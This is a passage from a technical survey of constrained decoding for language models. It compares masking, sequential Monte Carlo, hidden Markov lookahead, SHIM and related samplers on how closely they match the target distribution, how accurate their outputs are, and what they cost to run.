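| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.81 / 5.71 | 0.88 / 7.45 | 0.42 / 6.38 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.24 / 9.08 | 0.87 / 9.27 | 0.25 / 9.40 |
| o1 alone | 0.95 / 7.66 | 0.99 / 8.82 | 0.82 / 9.00 |

Compared with importance sampling, resampling raised fluency on all three sets, by between 0.4 and 1.2 points, while validity rose on two and fell on one. This is roughly what one would expect if the program already enforces most of the rule, because the weights would then mainly separate fluent text from clumsy text, and resampling would remove the clumsy text. The methods at the top have high fluency partly because the ratings include invalid outputs, and it is easier to write a fluent sentence if one ignores the rule. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than either Monte Carlo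 method on every measure, so the results show what a small model can do with help, but not that Monte Carlo methods outperform reasoning.

Grand and colleagues also found a case where resampling did harm. One task required a sentence containing certain words, and validity fell with more than eight particles. The required words are unlikely under the general prompt, so a particle that has just written one has a low weight. The program resampled after every word, so it removed the particles that were making progress. The same problem arose with A and B, where the penalty for one path comes before the penalty for the other. Grand and colleagues point out that waiting to resample until a particle reaches a required word would avoid this, but GPT-4o kept writing programs that resampled after every word, even when given a better program as an example.

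*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) applies sequential Monte Carlo to a constraint on sentence structure. The user specifies how the words should group into phrases, and a tagger scores how well each partial sentence fits. Agreement with the required structure, measured as an F1 score out of 100, rose from 12.31 for GPT2-large and 35.33 for Llama3-8B to about 93 for both, without a loss of fluency. The paper attributes this gain to combining the method with a suitable proposal distribution. Like importance weights, resampling can't make up for a proposal that rarely draws a good continuation.

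## Can the chance of a valid ending be estimated in advance?

Sequential Monte Carlo works badly if the proposal rarely draws a good continuation, or if a bad choice lowers the weight only at the end of the text. Knowing the expected future validity c(x) would solve both problems. Computing it exactly is infeasible, but several methods estimate it before they draw the first output. Some calculate it for a simpler model that approximates the language model, while others train a small predictor on samples.

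### Two uses for an estimate

Write h(x) for the estimate. A sampler can put h into the exact next-token rule in place of c and draw token t with probability

P(t | x) × h(xt) / H(x)

where H(x) is the sum of P(t | x) × h(xt) over all tokens. Masked decoding is the special case in which h is 1 for every valid prefix and 0 otherwise, and H(x) is then the allowed mass.

In the five-bit example, c is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. Suppose the estimate after the 0 is 1/8, twice the true value. The sampler then starts with 0 in 1 of 9 draws, or 11.1%. This is much closer to the target of 5.9% than masking's 50%, but drawing more outputs does not reduce the remaining error.

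The sampler can also treat this rule as a proposal and correct the remaining error with importance weights. Each step multiplies the weight by H(x)/h(x). If the estimate is perfect, H(x) equals h(x), so all weights stay equal and a single particle is enough. Otherwise, the error shrinks toward zero as the number of particles grows. The table shows the chance of returning 00000 when the sampler picks one output from a weighted batch.

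| Outputs in the batch | Proposal: mask | Proposal: estimate twice too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 27.9% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 6.2% |
| Target | 5.9% | 5.9% |

With a bad estimate, the sampler therefore needs more particles, but it still converges to the target as long as h is positive wherever a valid completion exists. If h is zero there, the proposal never draws that completion, and reweighting cannot restore it.

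With resampling, the estimate h should also enter the potential, so that the sampler compares partial outputs by P(x) × h(x). This product defines the sampler's intermediate targets. If h equals c, they are exactly the distributions of prefixes of outputs drawn from the final target. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues prove this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), and also show that the estimate of Z stays unbiased whatever intermediate potentials the sampler uses.

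Using the estimate only in the proposal can let resampling cancel the correction. Suppose the proposal follows the exact rule, so it starts with 0 in 1 of 17 draws, but the potential still counts every valid prefix equally. After the first bit, a particle that starts with 0 has a weight of (1/2)/(1/17), or 8.5, while one that starts with 1 has a weight of 0.53. Resampling at this point would bring back the even split that the proposal had just corrected, because each particle that starts with 0 has 16 times the weight of one that starts with 1. Later steps would have to correct the split again.

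### A mask that counts the remaining tokens

The simplest improvement keeps h as a yes-or-no value but makes it account for the length limit. Dang and colleagues permit a token only if a valid ending still fits within the remaining number of tokens. Their method handles constraints that a finite automaton can express, and it takes two passes over the automaton's states.

Take a record such as `{"x":417}`, and suppose the tokens are the opening `{"x":`, single digits and the closing brace. The backward pass starts at the end of the budget and works out from which positions the record can still be closed in time:

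| Tokens left | Positions from which a valid ending fits |
|---|---|
| 0 | Record closed |
| 1 | Record closed; after a digit |
| 2 | Record closed; after a digit; after the opening |
| 3 or more | All of these, and the start |

The forward pass tracks the text as the model writes it and finds the position each candidate token would lead to. With a budget of five tokens, one token is left after the opening and three digits. A fourth digit would lead to the position "after a digit" with no tokens left. The first row doesn't include that position, so the mask forbids the digit and allows only the closing brace. An ordinary mask would have allowed the digit too, which could have left the text unfinished when the budget ran out.

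Dang and colleagues store the automaton as matrices of zeros and ones, so that a graphics processor can check the whole vocabulary at once. They also allow nondeterministic automata, which can be in several states at the same time and can be far smaller than deterministic ones. In one of their examples, a function takes numbers x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, and a call must include at least one matching pair. A nondeterministic automaton can track each possible pair separately, so its size grows in proportion to n, while a deterministic one must track which numbers have appeared so far, so its size grows exponentially.

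The difference also matters for ordinary SQL. The grammar in their tests needed 7,999 nondeterministic states or 57,263 deterministic ones when built over characters. Building it over tokens raised the nondeterministic count to 31,858, and the deterministic version didn't fit in memory.

This approach doesn't directly cover every context-free grammar because finite automata can't handle unlimited nesting. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to context-free grammars with a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack of open structures to the finite states. For each state and stack up to a chosen height, the method computes how many tokens it takes to close all open structures, then discards any continuation that needs more tokens than the limit allows.

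Their method searches for the most probable valid output instead of sampling from the target distribution. Using its mask in a sampler would need some care, because the computed distance can be too high and the mask may then reject a prefix that could have finished in time. The sampler's outputs would still be valid, but it could never produce any that begin with a rejected prefix.

### A simpler model that can look ahead

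A mask that keeps the output within the budget still doesn't distinguish a likely ending from a nearly impossible one. Distinguishing them requires the total probability of all valid endings, which is easy to compute for a hidden Markov model.

A hidden Markov model generates text by moving among a fixed set of hidden states. At each step it picks the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state, then picks a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The states get their meaning from training, which might make one correspond to the middle of a number and another to the end of a sentence. A hidden Markov model is much cruder than a neural network, but its hidden state can carry information from before the previous token.

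Suppose k tokens are still to come, the hidden state is z and the automaton is in state s. The probability of a valid ending is then

hₖ(z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) × P(b | z′) × hₖ₋₁(z′, s′)

The sum runs over all hidden states z′ and all tokens b, and s′ is the automaton's next state. As with the simple Markov model earlier, a program computes these values backwards from the end of the text. For a given prefix, it then averages them over the possible hidden states, weighting each state by its probability given the prefix.

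The budget mask uses the same backward pass, with yes-or-no values in place of probabilities. Dang and colleagues show that the link is exact, because the automaton's matrices have the form of a hidden Markov model with unnormalised entries. Multiplying this model by the hidden Markov model that imitates the language model gives a third, in which each state pairs an automaton state with a state of the imitation model. If the automaton is deterministic, the product is the imitation model conditioned exactly on the constraint. If it is nondeterministic, an output that the automaton can accept in two ways counts twice, and the importance weights have to correct for this.

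### GeLaTo and Ctrl-G

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of pairing a language model with a hidden Markov model in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, which presents their system GeLaTo. They sampled unconstrained text from GPT2-large and trained a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states on it, which amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the language model to the hidden Markov model. GeLaTo then multiplies each token's probability by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance that the output will satisfy the constraint.

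Earlier systems, FUDGE and NADO, trained neural classifiers to make this estimate. A classifier has to be retrained for each new type of constraint and can't guarantee that the output obeys it. The hidden Markov model is trained only to imitate the language model's text, so it can be reused for any constraint the backward pass can handle. It also gives a probability of exactly zero to tokens that make the constraint impossible to satisfy, so the output always obeys the constraint.

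GeLaTo handled only one kind of requirement, that certain keywords appear in the output. On CommonGen, a benchmark in which the model writes a sentence using three to five given words, all its outputs contained the required words. Its sentences also overlapped more with human-written ones than NADO's did, with BLEU scores of 30.3 and 26.2 respectively when neither base model had been trained on the keywords. GeLaTo's BLEU score rose as its hidden Markov model fitted GPT2-large better during training, so the quality of the imitation matters.

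The successor, Ctrl-G, accepts any constraint written as a deterministic finite automaton. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) note that an automaton can represent any constraint if the output length is limited, so the practical question is how large the automaton has to be. When they required a sentence to end with "in the park", a masking tool attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, and its output ended "an heavily secured.in the park". Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

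The main test of Ctrl-G used a 7-billion-parameter language model and a hidden Markov model with about 2 billion parameters. Ctrl-G and GPT-4 had to continue stories or fill gaps in them, following rules about key phrases and length. Annotators who didn't know the rules rated the text from 1 to 5. Ctrl-G followed the rules every time, and 79% of its insertions both followed the rules and scored above 3, compared with 24% for GPT-4. For continuations, the figures were 92% and 56%. GPT-4's continuations had a higher average rating, 4.40 against 4.08, but often broke the rules.

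These results show that looking ahead produces fluent text under rules that an ordinary mask handles badly, but they don't show that the output follows the target distribution. Ctrl-G drew 128 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and kept the one to which its base model assigned the highest probability, while GeLaTo used beam search. Neither system uses importance weights to correct the hidden Markov model's errors in imitating the base model. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) applies the approach to properties such as style and safety, which have no logical definition, so a hidden Markov model can also be useful where no automaton exists.

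### A proposal that the weights can correct

Dang and colleagues add the missing weights by using the hidden Markov model inside sequential Monte Carlo. Their proposal isn't quite the rule with h described earlier. It draws token t with probability proportional to

P(t | x)ʷ × R(t | x)¹⁻ʷ

where R is the hidden Markov model's next-token probability after conditioning on the constraint, and w is a setting between 0 and 1. This weighted average of the two models comes from a variant of GeLaTo for language models that had already been trained to follow the constraint.

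This proposal would correct only part of the skew even if the hidden Markov model matched the language model exactly. The formula would then reduce to P(t | x) × c(xt)¹⁻ʷ. With w at 1/2, the five-bit example would start with 0 in 20% of draws, down from 50% with masking but still more than three times the target. An imperfect match adds another error, because R also includes the hidden Markov model's estimate of which tokens are likely. With enough particles, the weights correct both errors, but they can't correct a single output.

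With four particles, the budget mask raised the share of valid JSON outputs on the function-calling tasks described earlier from 95.3% to 100%, with or without the hidden Markov model. Increasing the number of particles to 16 barely helped the ordinary mask, so most of its failures probably came from a few tasks where nearly every particle exceeded the limit.

The share of correct calls rose more modestly:

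| Proposal | 2 particles | 16 particles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Budget mask and hidden Markov model, 1,024 states | 68.6% | 71.5% |
| Budget mask and hidden Markov model, 16,384 states | 69.2% | 71.6% |

An invalid call can't be correct, and with 16 particles the ordinary mask still left 4.6% of outputs invalid. That exceeds the accuracy difference of about two points, so the budget mask could account for the whole difference. But Dang and colleagues report that accuracy rises faster with the hidden Markov model than with the budget mask alone. The size of the model seems to matter little here, at least once there are enough particles.

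One experiment used a hidden Markov model with 1,024 states on 500 questions from Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query.

| Particles | Ordinary mask | Budget mask | Budget mask and hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

With one particle, the hidden Markov model lowers accuracy by 3.6 points compared with the ordinary mask. Dang and colleagues expected this, because a single particle gets no correction from resampling. The model probably needs correction because they trained it on outputs for many questions, and its formula doesn't include the question being asked. It can reflect general patterns in SQL, but it affects which column is chosen without any information about which one the user wants.

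With four particles, the same proposal is the best of the three. With eight, it leads the budget mask by 0.1 points, or less than one question out of 500. Its 1.9-point lead over the ordinary mask is about ten questions. Dang and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. The results support the view that a better proposal needs fewer particles, but the extra benefit of the probabilities over the budget mask is small and could be due to chance.

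Keyword constraints should be a more favourable case for estimating the chance of a valid ending. An ordinary mask only stops the text from ending too soon, because any unfinished sentence could still include the missing words later. On CommonGen, with GPT2-large and a limit of 32 tokens, Dang and colleagues used the hidden Markov model in both the proposal and the potential. For a given number of particles, this gave a higher BLEU score than using it in the proposal alone, as expected if resampling otherwise partly cancels the proposal's effect.

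All three tests measure the quality of the outputs without directly measuring how far their distribution is from the target. For function calls, Dang and colleagues compare accuracy with that of rejection sampling, which samples exactly from the target distribution. A method that has converged must match that accuracy, but a method with a quite different distribution can match it too.

### Reading the parser's state

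SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, predicts only whether the output will end up valid, instead of modelling the whole text. It bases the prediction on information the masking software already has.

To follow a grammar, this software uses a lexer and a parser. The lexer groups characters into the grammar's basic symbols, such as operators and names, and the parser tracks how those symbols fit together. Tokens often end in the middle of a symbol. In the expression `(bvand s t)`, for example, the model may write `(`, then `b` and `v`. The parser's state hasn't changed since the bracket, because the operator is unfinished. But the lexer has narrowed the operator down to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`, and the next token will usually determine which.

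SHIM predicts whether an output will end up valid from the recent parser states, the lexer state with the partly written symbol, and the candidate token. For each grammar, Özgü and colleagues draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the language model and run them through the parser. Each token becomes a training example, labelled by whether the complete output was valid. They then fit either a logistic regression or a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. During generation, the sampler multiplies each permitted token's probability by the prediction and rescales the results to sum to one. The mask stays in place, so SHIM keeps masking's guarantee, which FUDGE and NADO lack.

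With the fair coin, about 500 of the 1,000 training strings would start with 0, and about 31 of those would be valid. The estimate of c after a first 0 would usually be between 5% and 7%, and the true value is 6.25%. SHIM would start with 0 about 5% to 7% of the time, so it would remove nearly all the skew, starting with the first output.

Many prefixes share the same parser state, so SHIM can apply what it learns to text it has never seen, whereas ASAp has to correct each prefix separately. But SHIM must treat prefixes that share a state alike, even if the language model would continue them differently. For example, two programs may be at the same point in the grammar when one is almost finished and the other has barely begun.

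Very strict constraints are also a problem for SHIM. If only one unconstrained output in a thousand is valid, there is a 37% chance that the training set contains no valid outputs, which leaves SHIM with nothing to learn from. Like rejection sampling, SHIM needs the language model to produce valid outputs reasonably often without constraints.

### SHIM against masking and ASAp

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same 14 bit-vector grammars and four text-to-SQL queries they had used to measure masking. The table shows the KL divergence from the target to each method, averaged over all 14 grammars and then for five individual grammars. These five include every grammar where a full version of SHIM did worse than masking. "Token only" is a reduced version that doesn't use the parser or lexer state.

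| Grammar | Masking | SHIM, logistic regression | SHIM, neural network | SHIM, token only | ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 0.165 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.129 | 0.351 |
| bvsge_bvashr1 | 0.522 | 0.082 | 0.139 | 0.200 | 0.583 |
| ne_bvudiv1 | 0.248 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.197 |
| bvugt_bvurem0 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.146 | 1.078 |
| bvugt_bvurem1 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.094 | 0.308 |
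| bvsge_bvnot | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.177 | 0.148 |

On average, the full versions reduce masking's divergence by a factor of four to five. The neural network beats masking on 11 grammars and the logistic regression on 12. Where they do worse, the difference is small in absolute terms and masking already does little harm. On every grammar where masking's divergence exceeds 0.1, both versions reduce it, usually by a wide margin. Their similar averages suggest that the choice of inputs matters more than the predictor's complexity. Without the parser and lexer states, the average divergence is more than three times as high, and SHIM beats masking on only half the grammars.

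The SQL results are less consistent. All four queries come from Spider, and their grammars contain the names of tables and columns.

| Query | Masking | SHIM, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| store_product | 0.418 | 0.327 |
| entertainment_awards | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| cre_theme_park | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| election | 0.251 | 0.375 |

The neural network also did worse than masking on the election query, with a divergence of 0.431, as did every other method. This is the only one of the four queries that joins two tables, so the right column depends on which tables the query named earlier, and the parser state presumably doesn't record enough of that. The token-only version did worst on the awards query, with a divergence of 1.986. Two of that query's column names, `Num_of_Audience` and `NumOfAudience`, look almost the same, and a single token gives little indication of which one the model is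 writing. The token-only version did best of all the methods on the store query, where a fixed search pattern makes the next token very informative.

ASAp did not have the lowest divergence on any of the bit-vector grammars, or on any of the three SQL queries for which Özgü and colleagues report a figure. They left out the theme-park query because ASAp finished only after they simplified its vocabulary, which changes the target. But they stopped ASAp after 100 samples per grammar because more would have taken too long. Park and colleagues used 2,000 and still saw incomplete convergence.

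After 100 samples, ASAp still favours outputs it hasn't drawn yet, so it can be further from the target distribution than masking is, as it was on 11 of the 14 grammars. The comparison is fair for someone who can draw only 100 samples, but it doesn't show which method would be closer after thousands.

The comparison with masking is stronger evidence, but the score leaves out valid outputs missing from the 1,000 free samples. SHIM trains its predictor on a separate set of 1,000 free outputs, which includes plenty of examples like those in the test. If the predictor overestimated the chance of a valid ending in some rarely visited parser state, the sampler could produce too many outputs from that state without affecting the score. On four of the grammars, Özgü and colleagues varied how many valid outputs they used for the estimate. Divergence stayed low for the full versions of SHIM but rose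 for ASAp. This is reassuring about the size of the sample, but the score could still miss errors in rarely visited states.

SHIM's developers tested it themselves, on one language model, and hadn't released their code when the paper appeared in August 2026. Their pilot runs of CARS, which samples exactly, and the Markov chain method, which converges as it takes more steps, measured only speed, so the paper doesn't compare SHIM's accuracy with either. They say SHIM can be fitted once per grammar and reused for many requests. But c also depends on the prompt, and they report no test of a predictor fitted on one prompt and used on another. For a service that gets a different question each time, that test would matter more than a test on another grammar.

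### Learning the estimate and keeping the weights

SHIM has no importance weights, so drawing more samples does not remove its errors. Weights could be added, because the sampler computes the probability of drawing each token. A particle method could then use SHIM as its proposal and correct the remaining errors.

Zhao and colleagues train neural networks called *twist functions* to estimate the expected final potential of each prefix. For a yes-or-no constraint, this is the chance of a valid ending, c(x). Training raises the estimate for prefixes of outputs from the target and lowers it for prefixes that it currently rates too highly. In one test, a 33-million-parameter story model had to produce stories that a classifier gave more than a 99% probability of being toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Sequential Monte Carlo eventually came close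 to the target with the learned estimate only in the potential, and it needed orders of magnitude fewer particles when the estimate was also in the proposal. Resampling then made no difference, because the proposal already reflected how each prefix was likely to end. Zhao and colleagues checked how close the samples were to the target by bounding log Z from above and below, since a small gap between the bounds guarantees a small divergence from the target in both directions. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target, which is hard to get when valid outputs are very rare.

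## What does each correction cost to run?

Masking slows generation only slightly. On function-calling tasks with Llama-3.1-8B on a single H100 GPU, Dang and colleagues measured 1.69 milliseconds per token without a mask and 1.83 with one, or 8% more. Some corrections multiply the number of model calls for every output, while others need hours of preparation but then add little time to each request.

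In the table, a pass is the number of model calls needed to generate one complete output. The cache holds a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so that it doesn't recompute them at every token. Z is the acceptance rate.

| Method | Passes per returned output | Constraint checks | Extra memory | Preparation | When text can be shown | When the cost recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
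| Masked decoding | 1 | One mask per token | Parser state | Mask tables for the grammar | At once | New grammar |
| Rejection sampling | 1/Z on average | One per finished output | None | None | After an attempt succeeds | Every output |
| CARS | 1/Z at first, then fewer | One mask per token | Growing tree of invalid prefixes | Mask tables | After an attempt succeeds | New prompt |
| ASAp | 1 | One mask per token | Growing tree of saved probabilities | Mask tables | At once | New prompt |
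| Backtracking (AprAD, AdapTrack) | About 1.1 to 4.2 in tests | One token or one mask per step | Saved probabilities for one output | Depends on the checker | At the end | Every output |
| Markov chain with k steps | Up to k + 1 | One mask per regenerated token | One spare output | Mask tables | After the last step | Every output |
| Weighted batch of N outputs | N | One mask per token, or two to three single-token checks | N caches | Mask tables or none | After the whole batch ends | Every output |
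| Sequential Monte Carlo with N particles | N | As for a weighted batch, plus any costly checks | N caches, partly shared | Mask tables or none | Once all particles agree on it | Every output |
| SHIM | 1 | One mask per token, plus a prediction for each permitted token | Under 2 MiB | 1,000 free outputs and up to 5 minutes of fitting | At once | New grammar or model, perhaps new prompt |
| Budget mask | 1 | One automaton update per token | Automaton matrices | One automaton per constraint | At once | New constraint |
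| Hidden Markov lookahead | 1, or N with particles | Automaton and hidden Markov updates | Hidden Markov model and lookahead values | About 2 to 5 GPU hours, plus the automaton | At once with one particle | New model or constraint |

Rejection sampling is the only correction in the table that requires just the finished outputs, so it also works with a hosted model that doesn't provide token probabilities.

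### Time per token and time per output

Masking made each token slower in the H100 test, but Özgü and colleagues found that it reduced the total time to generate an output. With Mistral-7B, a bit-vector expression took 3.40 seconds without a mask and 2.97 with one, and a text-to-SQL query took 5.16 seconds without a mask and 3.86 with one. A mask can reduce the total time by shortening the output, for example by preventing the model from adding an explanation after the query.

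The same effect may explain why SHIM can be faster than masking even though it adds a calculation to every step. Its logistic version took 2.52 seconds per bit-vector expression, 15% less than masking. Özgü and colleagues suggest that plain masking sometimes leads the model into text that takes many tokens to finish, and that SHIM avoids this. Their explanation is plausible because masking can make a model open more brackets than it closes, as in the earlier example.

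But they don't report output lengths, and their other times fit the explanation less well. The neural-network version of SHIM took 3.64 seconds, although its outputs were about as close to the target. If the two versions' outputs are equally long, the 80-token limit means that the neural-network version takes at least 14 milliseconds longer per token, which is a lot for such a small network. On the SQL queries, both versions were slower than masking, and the order reversed, with 4.78 seconds for the logistic version and 4.54 for the neural network. Differences of about a second therefore probably reflect output length and unoptimised code as much as the methods. We can safely conclude only that SHIM runs at roughly the speed of masking.

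Times from different papers are even harder to compare. Dang and colleagues ran 16 outputs at once, and their 1.69 milliseconds is presumably the total time divided by all the tokens in the batch, because an H100 needs about 5 milliseconds just to read the weights of a model this size at 16-bit precision. If so, each output gained a token about every 27 milliseconds. Özgü and colleagues give seconds per output and don't name their hardware. Lipkin and colleagues give seconds per group of one, five or ten outputs, depending on the method. The only reasonably safe comparisons are ratios between methods on the same task in the same paper.

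### Methods that start again with each prompt

ASAp makes one pass per output, like masking, but in tests by Özgü and colleagues it took 16.62 seconds per bit-vector expression and 80.44 seconds per SQL query. They measured the SQL time after simplifying one of the four SQL grammars. With the full grammar, a single sample took about 84 minutes.

Running the model can't account for most of that time. Özgü and colleagues explain that ASAp tracks every possible reading of the text separately, and that the number of readings can grow explosively in a grammar with many similar names. They also measured memory growing by 7 to 8 MiB per generated token, or about 1.5 GiB for an output of 200 tokens. Saving the model's probabilities for all 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary would take only about an eighth of a MiB per step. The time and memory therefore seem to come more from the parser in ASAp's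 code than from the algorithm. A version built on a faster grammar engine might need little more time or memory per draw than masking, though it would still have to relearn its estimates for every prompt.

CARS also starts with an empty tree for each prompt, so the tree helps least with the first valid output. In the pilot by Özgü and colleagues, CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid output, and it averaged 1.8 to 2.6 attempts per valid output. The tree can also get large. The 764 million forbidden tokens that CARS recorded in the program-writing task described earlier would fill about 95 megabytes even at one bit each.

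In the same pilot, the Markov chain method took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output. Özgü and colleagues don't report how many steps the chain ran, which largely determines how long the method takes. The steps have to run one after another, so a larger server can't speed up a single chain much, although it can run several chains at once.

### Paying in advance

SHIM needs 1,000 unconstrained outputs for training. Generating them one at a time would take about 57 minutes at the speed Özgü and colleagues measured for bit-vector expressions, and fitting the predictor takes up to five minutes more. ASAp would take about 28 minutes to generate 100 outputs from one prompt, so it would be faster for a job of that size. Including training, SHIM would be faster beyond about 260 outputs.

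However, the training outputs can be generated many at a time. Dang and colleagues produced two million samples from Llama-3.1-8B in about two GPU hours using vLLM, or roughly 280 per second. At that rate, 1,000 outputs take a few seconds, and fitting the predictor takes most of the time. Fitting a separate predictor for each prompt might then be practical for prompts that are used many times, but five minutes is far too long for a question that a user asks once.

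The two million samples were for training the hidden Markov model. Training took another 0.2 to 3 GPU hours, depending on the number of hidden states. This happens once per language model and type of task, but the lookahead also slows down every token:

- With 1,024 hidden states, a token took 5.26 milliseconds, or 3.1 times as long as free generation.
- With 4,096 states, it took 8.23 milliseconds, or 4.9 times as long.
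- With 16,384 states, it took 17.30 milliseconds, or 10.2 times as long.

Dang and colleagues keep the largest model from being even slower by using a Monarch matrix, a structured matrix built from sparse factors, for the transitions between hidden states. This reduces the work for one transition from about 268 million operations to about 2 million.

The ratios could be worse in a production system. If the two million samples averaged 50 tokens, vLLM generated a token every 0.07 milliseconds, about 24 times faster than free generation in the timing test. Adding 3.6 milliseconds per token would make generation take about 50 times as long, unless the lookahead also gets much faster in large batches.

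The budget mask took 1.86 milliseconds per token, which differs from ordinary masking by 0.03 milliseconds, within the measurement error. Dang and colleagues don't report how long it takes to build the automaton, which would matter for a service that receives a new schema with each request.

The lookahead values can also use a lot of memory, because the sampler needs one for each combination of hidden state, automaton edge and position in the text. The SQL automaton over tokens has 31,858 states and at least roughly as many edges. With 1,024 hidden states and 128 positions, that makes more than four billion values. Storing them all at two bytes each would take about 8 gigabytes. The values depend on the constraint and the length limit but not on the prompt, so a server could keep them for a frequently used grammar.

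For text-to-SQL, running more particles with the simpler budget mask looks like a better use of computation than lookahead. At the measured speeds, one particle with the smallest hidden Markov model takes about as much computation as 2.8 particles with the budget mask. On the text-to-SQL test, eight particles with the budget mask were about one point more accurate than four lookahead particles and took roughly 70% of the computation. The speeds were measured on function calling, and lookahead probably takes more computation with the larger SQL automaton.

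### Checking the constraint

How long masking takes depends on how quickly a program can check the vocabulary. The rejection method of Lipkin and colleagues checks only the tokens it draws, and comes close to the speed of unconstrained generation. In their pattern-matching test, it took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 0.10 seconds for unconstrained generation. On the other four tasks, it took from 28% less to 59% more time than unconstrained generation.

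Loula and colleagues reduce the number of checks differently. Their sampler builds a string one character at a time, querying the parser at each point for the characters that may follow. It then picks one of the vocabulary tokens that match the beginning of this string and corrects the particle's weight to account for the tokens it never considered. The number of parser queries therefore depends on the length of the string instead of the size of the vocabulary.

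The costly checks, such as running a partial program, come on top of the mask. Loula and colleagues measured the following average times per token:

- 0.3 milliseconds for molecules
- 7 milliseconds for data science programs
- 11 milliseconds for planning goals
- 31 milliseconds for SQL

These checks often run on CPUs, which are cheaper than GPUs, and the program can reuse a result until the next complete statement or clause. Loula and colleagues therefore describe their method's overhead as minimal.

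That seems too optimistic, because it counts only resampling and the slow checks as overhead and leaves out the extra computation of generating ten particles instead of one output. A 31-millisecond check also takes about as long as one language model step in the H100 test, so it could roughly double the time per token. If 31 milliseconds is the time for a single particle, ten checks in a row would take about 300 milliseconds, but the machine had 12 virtual processors for most of the tasks, so it could run many of the checks in parallel.

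### Particles on a server

Generating ten outputs at once takes less than ten times as long as generating one, because a graphics processor has to read all the model's weights from memory at each step, and a single read can serve the whole batch. In the tests by Lipkin and colleagues, ten free outputs took 2.6 to 4.3 times as long as one. Part of this increase comes from waiting for the longest output.

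The weighted sampler with five particles took 2.6 to 5.0 times as long as generating a single output with masking. The highest ratio was for SQL, where the time rose from 1.07 to 5.33 seconds, so generating the particles in parallel saved almost no time. The checks probably took most of the time, since the code was plain Python.

Lipkin and colleagues say that their sampler is faster and more accurate than an earlier method that draws tokens without a mask and then filters the particles, but this depends on how many particles each method uses. In their main results, their sampler with five particles took longer than the earlier method with ten on three of the five tasks, including SQL (5.33 seconds against 2.89) and JSON (10.51 against 6.31).

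These times also assume that the graphics processor has spare capacity. A busy server already fills its batches with other users' requests, so ten particles take the place of ten requests. The user who gets the corrected output may wait only three or four times as long, but the request can use close to ten times as much of the server's capacity. For a company that pays for its hardware by the hour, the lost capacity matters more than the wait.

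Each particle also needs its own cache. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, the cache takes 128 KiB per token, so ten particles of 500 tokens need 625 MiB. A prompt of 2,000 tokens adds 250 MiB if all the particles share one copy, and ten times as much if each particle stores its own.

Resampling has to copy the cache of any particle it selects more than once. Loula and colleagues call the overhead of resampling negligible, but they count only the arithmetic for choosing the particles. Copying nine caches of 500 tokens should still take only about a millisecond on an A100, the processor they used for most tasks, as long as everything stays in its memory. A server that divides the cache into small blocks can avoid most of the copying by letting particles share blocks until their texts diverge. A simple program without this feature might recompute the cache from the text, which would be far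 slower.

The delay before a user sees any text may be the bigger obstacle for a chat service. With masked decoding, the server can send each token as soon as the sampler draws it. ASAp and SHIM also allow this because they never change a token they have already chosen. With rejection sampling or CARS, an attempt can fail at its last token, so the server has to wait for a complete valid output. It also has to wait with a Markov chain, which can replace the start of the output at any step, and with a backtracking sampler, which can delete it.

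Once every remaining particle begins with the same words, no later step can change those words, so the server can safely send them before generation ends. Frequent resampling soon gives the particles a shared beginning, but a sampler that resamples only when the weights become uneven may go hundreds of tokens without doing so, and the user would then see nothing until the end. The delay matters less when another program reads the output, as with most database queries and function calls, because that program usually needs the complete text anyway.

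## Does restoring the model's own odds give better outputs?

A sampler can match the target distribution exactly and still return bad outputs. The target keeps the model's relative odds among valid outputs, so matching it helps only if the model tends to give good outputs more probability than bad ones.

### When the skew helps

Masking produces an output more often than an exact sampler does if the output's product of allowed masses, L, is smaller than the acceptance rate, Z. It therefore does better when those outputs are correct. In the five-bit example, masking produces 00000 with probability 50% and 11111 with probability 3.1%, while an exact sampler produces each with probability 5.9%. Masking is more likely to give the right answer if that answer is 00000, and less likely if it is 11111.

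Restoring the model's odds can help because a low probability from a capable model is usually good evidence against an output. In the PyTorch example, masking raised the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.20% to 57.70%, and the lower figure was the better guide. But a weak model may give wrong outputs more probability than right ones. An exact sampler then reproduces the mistake, and masking may do better by luck. On some problems, Park and colleagues got far more correct programs from ASAp than from masking, and on others they got far fewer. Loula and colleagues saw only modest gains from the weights.

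Models whose probabilities are the most reliable guide to output quality also tend to need the correction least, because most of their unconstrained outputs already satisfy the constraint and masking changes little. The correction should matter most when a capable model is held to a rule it couldn't predict, such as a ban on functions missing from the installed version of a library.

A user who wants a single answer may do better to draw a large batch and take the answer with the highest total weight than to take one draw from the target distribution. If the target gives the right answer a probability of 40% and no other answer more than 10%, a single exact draw would be wrong 60% of the time, while the highest-weight answer from a large batch would nearly always be right.

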